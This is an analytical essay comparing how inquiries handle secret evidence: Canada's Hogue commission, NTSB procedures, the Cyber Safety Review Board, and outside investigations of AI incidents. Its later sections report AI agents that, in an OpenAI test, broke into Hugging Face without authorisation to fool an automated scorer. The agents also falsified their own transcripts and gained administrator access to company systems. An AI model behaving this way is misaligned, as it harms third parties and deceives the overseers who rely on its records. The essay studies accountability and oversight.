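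Readers can at least see where the gaps are, but cutting a finished text removes some kinds of sentence much more often than others. One paragraph begins with the claim that some elected officials "began wittingly assisting foreign state actors soon after their election". A bracketed note replaces the three sentences of examples that followed and describes them in general terms. Security reviewers can easily clear a broad accusation because it reveals no source, but they can't as easily clear the details a reader would need to judge it.

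The alternative is to write for release from the start. The author bases each finding on evidence that is already public or that the government has agreed to release, and puts anything that only secret evidence can support in a supplement. If the publishable evidence supports only a weaker claim, the author can see this while writing and word the finding to match.

Hogue's public hearings ended on 12 April 2024 and her initial report was due on 3 May, so her staff had three weeks to write it, get it through security review, translate it and print it. They relied mainly on information that had come out at the hearings, which shortened the review. The final report used much more classified material and needed a longer review, and the government extended her deadline by a month. The Attorney General could read both reports in advance and object to passages, but could not simply delete them.

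A report written this way depends on what the government has already agreed to release, so any bias in those decisions carries over into the report. In Hogue's final report, chapters that discuss intelligence therefore begin with a warning that the information may be incomplete.

### "Semi-witting or witting"

The committee's most damaging claim was that some parliamentarians were, in the intelligence services' words, "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign interference. Hogue took "witting" to mean acting with knowledge and "semi-witting" to mean acting with partial knowledge or wilful blindness. The committee gave five examples, including accepting disguised funds from foreign missions and passing on confidential information, and attributed them to "a few Parliamentarians".

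Many people took the claim as fact. Stars and Stripes (2024) opened its article by stating flatly that Canadian lawmakers had taken money from foreign powers and colluded with foreign officials, and only later called these "claims". Protesters near the House of Commons shouted "traitors" at parliamentarians, including Jenny Kwan, a member of Parliament (MP) who was herself an alleged target of foreign interference. CJME reported that Dominic LeBlanc, then public safety minister, told the inquiry that the talk of traitors was a "partisan exaggeration".

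When the House of Commons asked Hogue to look into the matter, her team traced the committee's claims back to their sources. Even the classified version of the committee's text named no parliamentarians, so the team and CSIS had to work out from the footnotes whom the committee meant. In July 2024 commission counsel asked for the documents cited in those footnotes, then for the underlying intelligence in as raw a form as possible. They put written questions to the government about each claim and examined senior officials in private. They then published summaries of that testimony so that participants could question officials in public in October.

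Hogue describes the main discrepancies in her final report. Some concern wording that appeared only in the committee's classified version.

| What the committee reported | What Hogue's team found |
|---|---|
| An elected official gave Indian officials confidential information | The government had already made the information public |
| One MP helped a foreign state on two occasions | The intelligence appeared to concern two different MPs |
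| CSIS had assessed that a particular state had compromised an MP | CSIS was repeating a third party's words, which were about a different state |
| A parliamentarian dealt with an undeclared intelligence officer, in other words a spy | Canada knew the officer's role and had accepted the posting, and the parliamentarian probably knew it too |
| A former MP gave a foreign intelligence officer confidential, privileged information | The information was neither classified nor legally privileged, and CSIS did not know whether anyone had asked the MP to keep it confidential |
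| A foreign state supported a "witting politician" | CSIS thought the politician had knowingly accepted help, but had not concluded that the politician knew it was foreign interference |

CSIS first made the mistake about India when it concluded that the information was confidential without checking public sources. It repeated the mistake in a classified annual report to its minister, which the committee relied on. CSIS eventually agreed that it had no indication that the official had shared anything confidential.

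Something similar happened with a list of seven major suspected cases of interference that the government prepared for the commission. CSIS had considered the sources for one case reliable, but withdrew it after finding public information that disproved its central claim. CSIS had never verified the claim because the MP involved was not the subject of its investigation.

Open sources exposed both mistakes, which secrecy had helped to hide. If the committee had been able to publish what the official supposedly told India, any journalist could have noticed that the government had already announced it.

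The committee introduced other errors itself. It examined about 4,000 documents, but by its own account it drew mostly on briefings and summary assessments written for senior officials. It was often summarising summaries, which makes it easy to lose small qualifications. Dropping a few words can turn "Someone told CSIS the MP was compromised" into "CSIS assessed that the MP was compromised". The committee's footnotes cite a "factual review" of its report by CSIS, dated January 2024. Whatever that review covered, these errors remained in the report that the committee delivered two months later.

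The word "witting" caused a different problem. CSIS investigates foreign states and rarely investigates parliamentarians, so most of what it learns about them is incidental. Hogue compares this to police investigating a criminal gang and learning that it believes it can corrupt a public official, which reveals far more about the gang than about the official. In most of the cases the committee described, CSIS had not assessed whether the parliamentarian knew what was going on. The committee generally made that judgement itself, although it had presented the phrase as the intelligence services' own.

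Hogue concluded that some of the committee's findings were more definitive than the intelligence could support, and that she had seen no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. She did not dismiss the committee's concerns. CSIS witnesses told her of worrying relationships between elected officials and foreign states, and CSIS still regarded the former MP's decision to share information with a foreign officer as a red flag. She could not test the related allegation that this MP had sought a meeting abroad with a senior intelligence official, because CSIS produced nothing more about it.

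Her method was also better at finding exaggeration than omission. Her team started from the committee's most serious claims and checked whether the evidence supported them, so it might not have found a case that the committee had missed or played down. One of her corrections even increases the number of parliamentarians under suspicion, since two MPs had apparently done what the committee attributed to one.

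The committee's members had clearance, read thousands of secret pages and seem to have acted in good faith, but they still got important details wrong. Hogue's lawyers could trace a single sentence back to the original report and question the agency that wrote it. A summary's reliability depends on this kind of checking, and the checker has to be independent of the agency because CSIS had made some of the mistakes. Most readers will never see the originals, but they can ask whether anyone outside the agency has compared them with the summary.

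Hogue's correction is itself a summary of secret evidence. She acknowledged that removing detail for security could mislead readers, and wrote that she could "only hope, not guarantee" that her commission had avoided this. But she published several of the qualifications that such summaries usually omit. For example, she revealed, without identifying the person, that CSIS had been quoting a third party. So agencies that leave out all information about reliability are probably being more cautious than necessary, at least some of the time.

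Hogue's conclusion about parliamentarians as a group also can't clear any individual. In a submission before the final report, Kwan (2024) asked for a parliamentary process to assess the allegations and dispel the "cloud of suspicion". Hogue's finding reduces that suspicion but does not replace such a process.

### What the classified supplement might contain

The supplement to Hogue's final report went to the cabinet, which can share it with the leaders of recognised parties who have the necessary clearance. In her foreword to the Foreign Interference Commission's *Report Summary* (2025), she told the public that "nothing in this supplement contradicts the findings and conclusions of my report".

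This assures the public that she did not tell them one thing and the cabinet another, and people with reasons to look for a contradiction can check it. An opposition leader with clearance who found one could not publish the secret passage, but could probably say that the two texts did not match. This safeguard is weaker if opposition leaders have no clearance.

However, a secret can be important without contradicting anything. The passages of the Arar report that the court released didn't overturn Justice Dennis O'Connor's findings, but they revealed something important about what Canadian officials had known. Hogue's supplement could contain similarly important details and her statement would still be accurate.

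Readers also can't tell how strong the secret evidence is, or which of her public findings depend on it. A future commissioner could mark the findings that rest mainly on secret evidence, so that readers know which ones they are taking on trust. In some cases the mark itself might tell a foreign state that Canada had a source, so the commissioner would have to leave those findings unmarked.

### How people received the final report

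Vincent Rigby, a former national security and intelligence adviser to the prime minister, wrote in Policy Options that the report had landed with a "dull thud". It dropped out of the headlines after about a week of muted coverage and a few critical editorials, partly because President Trump's threats to Canadian sovereignty had taken over the news. The report contained no sensational revelations, and David Johnston had already published many of the same conclusions in May 2023, including that the government had handled intelligence poorly in places.

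Rigby nevertheless thought the inquiry was clearly worthwhile, mainly because Hogue had discredited the suggestion that some parliamentarians were traitors. CTV News also listed that finding first among its takeaways. Johnston could not have corrected this suggestion in his report because it came out a year before the committee's.

Hogue saw letting people watch the evidence come out as part of an inquiry's purpose, and her Foreign Interference Commission worked in public far more than Johnston did. Johnston's critics had to take his word for most of what he had read, but anyone can read the commission's roughly 2,300 public exhibits, including the topical summaries, and the testimony of officials questioned by other participants' lawyers. The Government of Canada called this level of transparency unprecedented, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

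Hearing the evidence in public was useful even where the conclusions stayed the same. A second investigator with many more documents had reached Johnston's main conclusions, and outsiders could now examine part of the reasoning. But this mostly helped people who followed the hearings or later read the record. The committee's accusation had dominated Canadian politics for weeks, and if Rigby is right about the coverage, many people who heard it probably never heard the correction.

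## How accident investigators protect trade secrets and recordings

Most of the secrets in Hogue's inquiry belonged to governments, but many of the secrets in a plane crash investigation belong to companies, such as the manufacturer's design data and the airline's maintenance records. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has spent decades collecting confidential company material and deciding how much of it to publish, which is why people who want an official investigator for AI incidents often use it as a model.

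A public inquiry has to be set up from scratch after the event, whereas the NTSB already has its staff, powers and secrecy rules when an accident happens. The NTSB looks for the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat. It does not assign blame or decide who is legally liable.

### Powers on the first day

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022), which collects the rules of US agencies, lets an NTSB investigator enter the accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, copy correspondence of any date, and question anyone with relevant knowledge. An airline must keep its recorders, internal documents and memoranda about an accident until the NTSB allows otherwise. It can't lawfully discard a memo even if investigators haven't asked for it yet.

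The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies unless investigators suspect a crime, and it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. If a company ignores a subpoena, the NTSB can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the judge can punish further refusal as contempt under the U.S. Code. The NTSB's own fines are small by comparison, with a maximum of $1,850 in the 2022 rules.

A witness may bring one representative to an NTSB interview. The representative can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. Airlines and pilots' unions wanted witnesses to have two representatives, one from the employer and one from the union. The NTSB refused because the representative is there to advise the witness.

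### Bringing the manufacturer inside

The investigator in charge can invite organisations to join the investigation as "parties". A party must have some connection to the accident, such as through its employees or products, and must be able to lend technical experts. If an engine failed in flight, the parties might include the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, has a right to take part in an aviation case.

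Everyone who represents a company in an NTSB investigation signs the *Certification of Party Representative*. They accept that they may not withhold any relevant information, and certify that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. People who hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers may not serve. The NTSB also excludes most executives and almost all outside consultants, so the representatives are mainly engineers and operators who know the equipment.

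The work then goes through these steps:

1. The investigator in charge assigns the experts to groups, each led by an NTSB employee and responsible for one aspect of the accident.
2. Each group writes field notes, and every member signs them, adding any objections.
3. The group's leader turns the notes into a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy.
4. The NTSB puts the factual reports in the public docket, an online file of evidence for that accident.
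5. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings. These go into the docket too.
6. The members of the Board debate the final report at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them.

A company that reviews its own conduct after an accident must tell the investigator in charge about the review and hand over the findings, marking any part it considers legally privileged. The NTSB then decides whether the investigation requires publishing that part.

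Parties also must not release information from the investigation before the NTSB does, except to colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem. They must not comment publicly on the probable cause until the Board adopts its final report. A company that breaks these rules can lose its party status and its early access to the evidence, a serious loss for a manufacturer that needs to know quickly whether its other aircraft are safe.

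### Who decides about a trade secret

The NTSB's rule for trade secrets is close to the opposite of originator control, because the company makes the claim and the investigators decide.

According to the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), a company must mark every page that it believes contains a trade secret or confidential commercial information. Investigators consider the company's concerns when they decide what they need for the report. If they want to use marked material, the NTSB's lawyers ask them why they need it and then negotiate with the company's lawyers, who can't join the investigation itself. The two sides might agree, for example, to report that a part failed below its rated load but leave out the recipe for the alloy. If they can't agree, the NTSB publishes the material after at least ten days' written notice, which presumably gives the company time to ask a court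 to step in.

The statute behind this procedure, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, lets the NTSB publish confidential business information "to protect health and safety". The company must first have a chance to comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. The NTSB interprets the phrase to cover any information needed to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of probable cause. It must still protect confidentiality, so it publishes as little of the secret as it can.

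Boeing objected to this interpretation, but the NTSB kept it. Boeing said the NTSB could end up publishing many of the company's trade secrets when their connection to public safety was "attenuated at best", and wanted disclosure only where travellers faced an imminent risk. Boeing had a point about the wording, since explaining a past crash doesn't always protect anyone from a present danger. But under Boeing's version, the NTSB might have been unable to explain a crash once the manufacturer had fixed the fault.

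Material from investigations led by other countries has stronger protection. The NTSB can't release its records of such an investigation until the other country publishes its final report, the other country agrees to the release, or two years have passed since the accident. This resembles originator control with an expiry date. Hogue had no comparable time limit for the intelligence from Canada's allies.

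### Why the conclusions stay out of damages suits

After a crash, the families of the dead often sue the companies that took part in the investigation. US law forbids using any part of the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), Congress imposed the ban to keep the NTSB out of such suits and to prevent it from unduly influencing them. Without the ban, a jury might adopt the official finding of probable cause, even though the investigators had never tried to decide who was legally at fault.

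The ban covers the NTSB's conclusions but not the facts it has gathered. Lawyers can use the factual reports in court, and investigators can testify about what they saw, though only in depositions or written answers. Party representatives certify that neither they nor their companies will claim legal privilege over information they received through the investigation.

| Material | Does the NTSB publish it? | Can people use it in a damages suit? |
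|---|---|---|
| Factual reports | Yes, in the docket | Yes |
| Final report and probable cause | Yes | No |
| Trade secrets | Only as far as the report needs them | The NTSB may supply them under a court order that protects them |
| Cockpit transcript | The relevant parts | Unpublished parts only if a judge finds them necessary for a fair trial |
| Cockpit recording | No | Only if a judge finds it necessary for a fair trial, and under seal |

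The protection therefore encourages candour less than it may seem to. An engineer can help investigators find a design fault without worrying that a lawyer will read the investigators' conclusions to a jury. A company also has less reason to fight over the wording of those conclusions, as companies and officials did in Krever's blood inquiry. But the ban gives the company no reason to volunteer a damaging document, because the facts in it can still reach a courtroom. To get such documents, the NTSB relies on subpoenas and the threat of expelling the company from the investigation. It is hard to measure how much candour this arrangement produces, because outsiders rarely learn what a company chose not to mention.

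### Do the parties shape the inquiry?

The experts in the party system often work for companies that may later have to pay damages. They help to collect and describe the facts on which NTSB staff base their analysis, though they don't write the conclusions. The bar on lawyers and claimants' representatives is also uneven, because it excludes the manufacturer's lawyers but not its engineers, while nobody in the groups represents the bereaved families.

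During the 2017 rule changes, the head of the aviation section of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, made a more specific complaint that a manufacturer could hide evidence by giving it to the NTSB as "voluntarily-provided safety information". The NTSB may not disclose such information if it is unrelated to an investigation and disclosure would discourage companies from sharing more. A document about the crash itself shouldn't qualify for this protection. The complaint is stronger for records of similar faults on other flights, which a manufacturer could call unrelated. But the rule restricts only the NTSB and other agencies, so a claimant could still demand the original from the manufacturer.

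The NTSB defends the party system mainly on practical grounds. According to its *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,000 aviation cases and 500 other accidents a year, or about six per employee, counting those who aren't investigators. It could not keep its own experts on every aircraft and engine, and the people who built a machine usually know the most about it. They can also start correcting a defect as soon as the investigation reveals it.

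This is a convincing argument that investigators need the companies' help. The investigation's independence depends more on the NTSB's control of the groups and on the parties having different interests. An engine maker has good reason to point out a mistake in the airline's account, and vice versa. This safeguard would be weaker for an AI system that a single company designed, trained and operated, because there might be no other party that knew the system well enough to contradict the company.

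### Recordings of the cockpit

Cockpit microphones record everything pilots say, and international rules limit how others may use those recordings, partly so that crews and witnesses will keep cooperating with investigators. The main rule, paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, covers cockpit recordings, their transcripts and witness statements. Authorities may not make this material available for purposes other than investigating accidents or incidents unless a designated body decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation or future ones.

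The United States has told the international body that it handles witness statements differently, because US law requires the government to report the facts of every civil aviation accident. The NTSB therefore decides whether to publish an interview.

US law gives the NTSB less choice about cockpit recordings. It may never publish the audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. It releases them at the public hearing if it holds one, and otherwise when most of the factual reports go into the docket. A judge can let someone suing over a crash obtain the audio, but only after listening to it in private and finding that the person can't have a fair trial without it. Under U.S. Code provisions on court evidence, the judge must then limit its use to that case.

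### The sound in the picture

In May 2026 the NTSB learned that it had in effect published some cockpit audio by accident. During its investigation of the 2025 crash of UPS Flight 2976, a cargo flight, in Louisville, Kentucky, it had put an image of the sound spectrum from the cockpit recorder in the docket. The image shows how strong each pitch was at each moment, and investigators use such images to identify noises such as alarms or engine vibration. Software can read those values from the image and calculate a sound that would produce them. The result is only approximate because the image leaves out some information about the sound waves.

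Someone did this, and a clip began to circulate. It covered the last 30 seconds of the flight, with background noise and echoes, and included recordings from NTSB tests on another aircraft, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KION. An NTSB spokesperson told CNN that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture".

The NTSB shut down its entire docket system, including files on accidents unrelated to UPS. *Docket Status*, the notice that replaced the files, attributed the problem to "advances in image recognition and computational methods". It repeated that federal law prohibits the release of cockpit audio and said the agency was examining the scope of the issue. In a later statement to NPR, reported in *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), the agency named artificial intelligence as the cause. By 30 May the NTSB had restored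 most dockets, including the one for Flight 2976, but was still reviewing 41.

Closing everything was drastic, but the NTSB had been publishing this type of material for years and could not know straight away which old files contained a usable image. A 2024 law had given the agency until 16 May 2026 to put all its public dockets online, whatever their age, and it closed the system that same month. The closure did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and the ban on publishing recordings applies to the NTSB, not to people who rebuild them.

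The mistake resembles the mosaic effect that worried the Canadian government, except that a single document was enough. The staff had apparently considered whether a person could make out the recording by looking at the image, but not what a computer could recover from it. Computers can recover more as software improves, so an image that was safe to publish ten years ago may not be safe now. A transcript doesn't carry the same risk, because nobody can recover a pilot's voice from typed words. The NTSB has continued to release information from cockpit recorders. In September 2026, after an Amazon Air cargo plane overran a runway and five people died, ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026) reported that the agency would publish a readout.

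### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The nearest American precedent for investigating a software incident in this way, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lasted less than three years. The Department of Homeland Security created it in February 2022, following an order from President Biden, to examine major cybersecurity incidents and recommend improvements. Its members were volunteers from government and private companies. The department's cybersecurity agency ran and paid for it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The board was modeled on the NTSB but could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies agreeing to answer its questions.

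The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into the email accounts of senior US officials. Microsoft cooperated with the review, but the report still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

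The board also criticised what Microsoft had told the public. In September 2023, while the review was under way, the company published a blog post with a likely explanation for the theft. By November it had told the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions. A party to an NTSB investigation could not have published its own theory of the cause. Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate, since the US government was a victim and a major customer. A company with less to lose might have declined, and the board could have done little about it.

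In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including its AI Safety and Security Board, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. The department's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Cyber Safety Review Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into US telecommunications companies. SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire* reported that the dismissals halted the investigation, though former members could apply to return.

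The NTSB would have been much harder to close, because Congress created it by statute and a department can't abolish it with a memo. In May 2025 Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the cyber board, arguing that its reviews had played a vital role in national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). The board does not appear to have returned.

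## How AI companies let outsiders investigate incidents

After a plane crash, the NTSB can obtain the manufacturer's records even if the company objects. Outsiders who want to investigate an AI incident have mostly needed the company's permission, and the company decides what they may read and how much of it they may publish.

The fullest example so far is the outside investigation of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was using cybersecurity exercises to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Around 1,200 agents began cooperating without authorisation, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

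OpenAI didn't notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

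### Seven questions and a fixed period

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two METR staff members did the work with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that they and OpenAI had settled on:

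1. Which AI models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the exercises contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions that METR had published the day before in a proposal for how such investigations should work.

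All seven concern the agents and their task. None covers which people at OpenAI saw an early warning or what they did about it, whereas Hogue's terms of reference in Canada included who in government knew what and how they responded. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

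OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. For the earlier days, they had one transcript (the stored record of what an agent read, wrote, reasoned and did) and OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it ended the period there because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, which fits Hugging Face's account.

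The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

They also couldn't run the main model, an unreleased research system behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had proposed that outside investigators be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

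The seventh question shows why that matters. A large share of the exercises were impossible to solve as set, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that this had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. That is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but they had no way to test it directly by giving the same model only solvable exercises and seeing whether it still cheated.

### Finding out what was missing

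The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, ending on 31 July. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' messages. When they asked for more, it supplied another 200 or so transcripts, and late on the last day it handed over the full message archive, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't reach confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps publicly. OpenAI accepted, saying the broader set would need substantial extra time, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

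On that second visit they found a way to measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts. The message archive was a separate record of the same events, so each message should have appeared in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could match only three of those 15 to a transcript. OpenAI then ran the test on about 300 messages, matched a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It had originally selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion that it already knew about, and that search had missed most of what happened.

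OpenAI invited the investigators back a third time, for 15 and 16 August, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. They repeated the test and matched 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts probably held a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

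The investigators learned from the extra data, only on their third visit, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. An investigator who relies on transcripts therefore has to check whether they are accurate as well as whether any are missing.

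A second record let outsiders catch the company's mistake in about a week. The Afghanistan Inquiry had no such test for the Ministry of Defence's files.

OpenAI was not obliged to supply the third set of data. It may have done so out of goodwill, and its researchers were by all accounts helpful. But the investigators also had the right to describe the gaps in their evidence, and OpenAI planned to publish its own account on the same day. It would have been embarrassing for OpenAI if the investigators had reported that they covered less than a third of the activity. The right to publish limitations probably gave them some of the leverage that Hogue got from the threat of going to court.

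### Reading the evidence with the model under investigation

The investigators had six days on site, and most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to nearly a billion words, which would take one person about 36 years to read full-time.

The three investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, which was hard because the messages and the reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full collection for particular kinds of behaviour, and had little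 time to read the results of three of them. One of those three was for agents evading security checks, which bears directly on the question about concealment.

The AI agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often took the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and that the change's own description was dishonest. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught it.

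A model from another developer would have avoided that particular conflict, but OpenAI would have had to show its confidential records to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided sharing them by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. That model would probably have analyzed the records less well, but comparing its answers with GPT-5.6 Sol's might have exposed some of the slant.

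### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. This power is close to originator control and is the opposite of the NTSB's rule for trade secrets.

Most of the redactions protected intellectual property. They covered, for example, how OpenAI trained and used the main model, how long the transcripts were, and how many agents it launched. They also covered part of a method that the investigators used to estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts. That last redaction limits readers more than the others because it prevents them from checking one of the calculations behind the claim that the data was nearly complete.

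The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI set an unusual limit on quotation and allowed them to publish thirty. They paraphrased others and put each paraphrase in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they weren't sure of. They left out one passage because a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty than they had.

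A paraphrase of this material is partly an interpretation, because the agents wrote in private shorthand. It can also lose qualifications, as the Canadian parliamentary committee's summaries did. The brackets reduce these risks somewhat by showing which words came from the agents, which came from the investigators, and where the investigators were guessing.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is more informative than Hogue's assurance that her secret supplement contradicted nothing in her public report. If the investigators are right, every redaction that matters to their conclusions is noted. However, the statement covers only the conclusions they were allowed to reach, not the questions that the agreement excluded.

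OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

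Investigators rarely admit this, and the admission makes the rest of the report more credible, though readers still can't tell which sentences would have been harsher. Anyone who investigates by invitation has to think about being invited back, a concern Hogue and O'Connor didn't have with the Canadian government.

### What critics said, and the replies

Critics objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's control over the text, and some said the work should not be called independent. They pointed out that the company had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data, paid for the computing and edited the result. It could also decline to ask METR next time.

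Their strongest example is the end date of METR's investigation. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Casey Newton notes that this fell outside METR's scope and that OpenAI said little about it. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up hidden copies of themselves inside the company, though Patel doubted that they had. The end date was reasonable for an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but it left OpenAI to investigate the most alarming question about itself.

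The defenders first replied that OpenAI had no legal duty to do any of this. Newton, who is worried about the incident, makes the same point, and it is fair. The investigators had no subpoena, and the realistic alternative in August was a report by OpenAI alone.

That report, which came out on the same day, suggests how much readers would have lost. Forlini found that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents, and all of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. In the 91-page outside report, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers to the exercises, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. People had believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

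The second reply was that OpenAI had provided more data when the investigators asked. This is true, and it weakens the charge that the company hand-picked the evidence. But although OpenAI filled gaps in the answers to the seven questions, the investigation's scope never expanded beyond those questions.

Wijk and colleagues also called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. It set a useful standard on some points, especially the test for missing data and the duty to tell readers about redactions. But another company could as easily cite it as a precedent for choosing the dates and questions itself. METR's own proposal allowed for quick, narrow investigations to establish basic facts, followed by fuller ones lasting weeks or months. The August work was a quick, narrow investigation, and as of early December no outsider has published a fuller one.

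### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR had accepted tighter restrictions elsewhere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a safety report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The terms let Anthropic veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. But they worked only from Anthropic's document, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't see the evidence behind it.

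In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, with a role that would include reporting incidents. He compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. It argues that it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

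The first results show that redactions meant to be narrow can still cover a lot of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

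That reason is legitimate, and METR had the right to say what had happened, but readers still have to take the link between evidence and conclusion largely on trust. They might have to take less on trust in an incident report, because an account of what went wrong usually depends less on how the company trains its models. The Hugging Face redactions suggest that such an account can still involve training details, particularly when someone asks how a model came to behave badly.

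SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

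The comparison with banks is weakest on authority, because a bank can't make its supervisors leave. The social ties are harder to judge. The people who understand these systems come from a small community, and the NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers for much the same reason. But NTSB staff direct those engineers, and nobody directed METR in that way.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations that would work on its premises: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject, such as a large training run or the company's internal tests, but none of the subjects is a particular incident.

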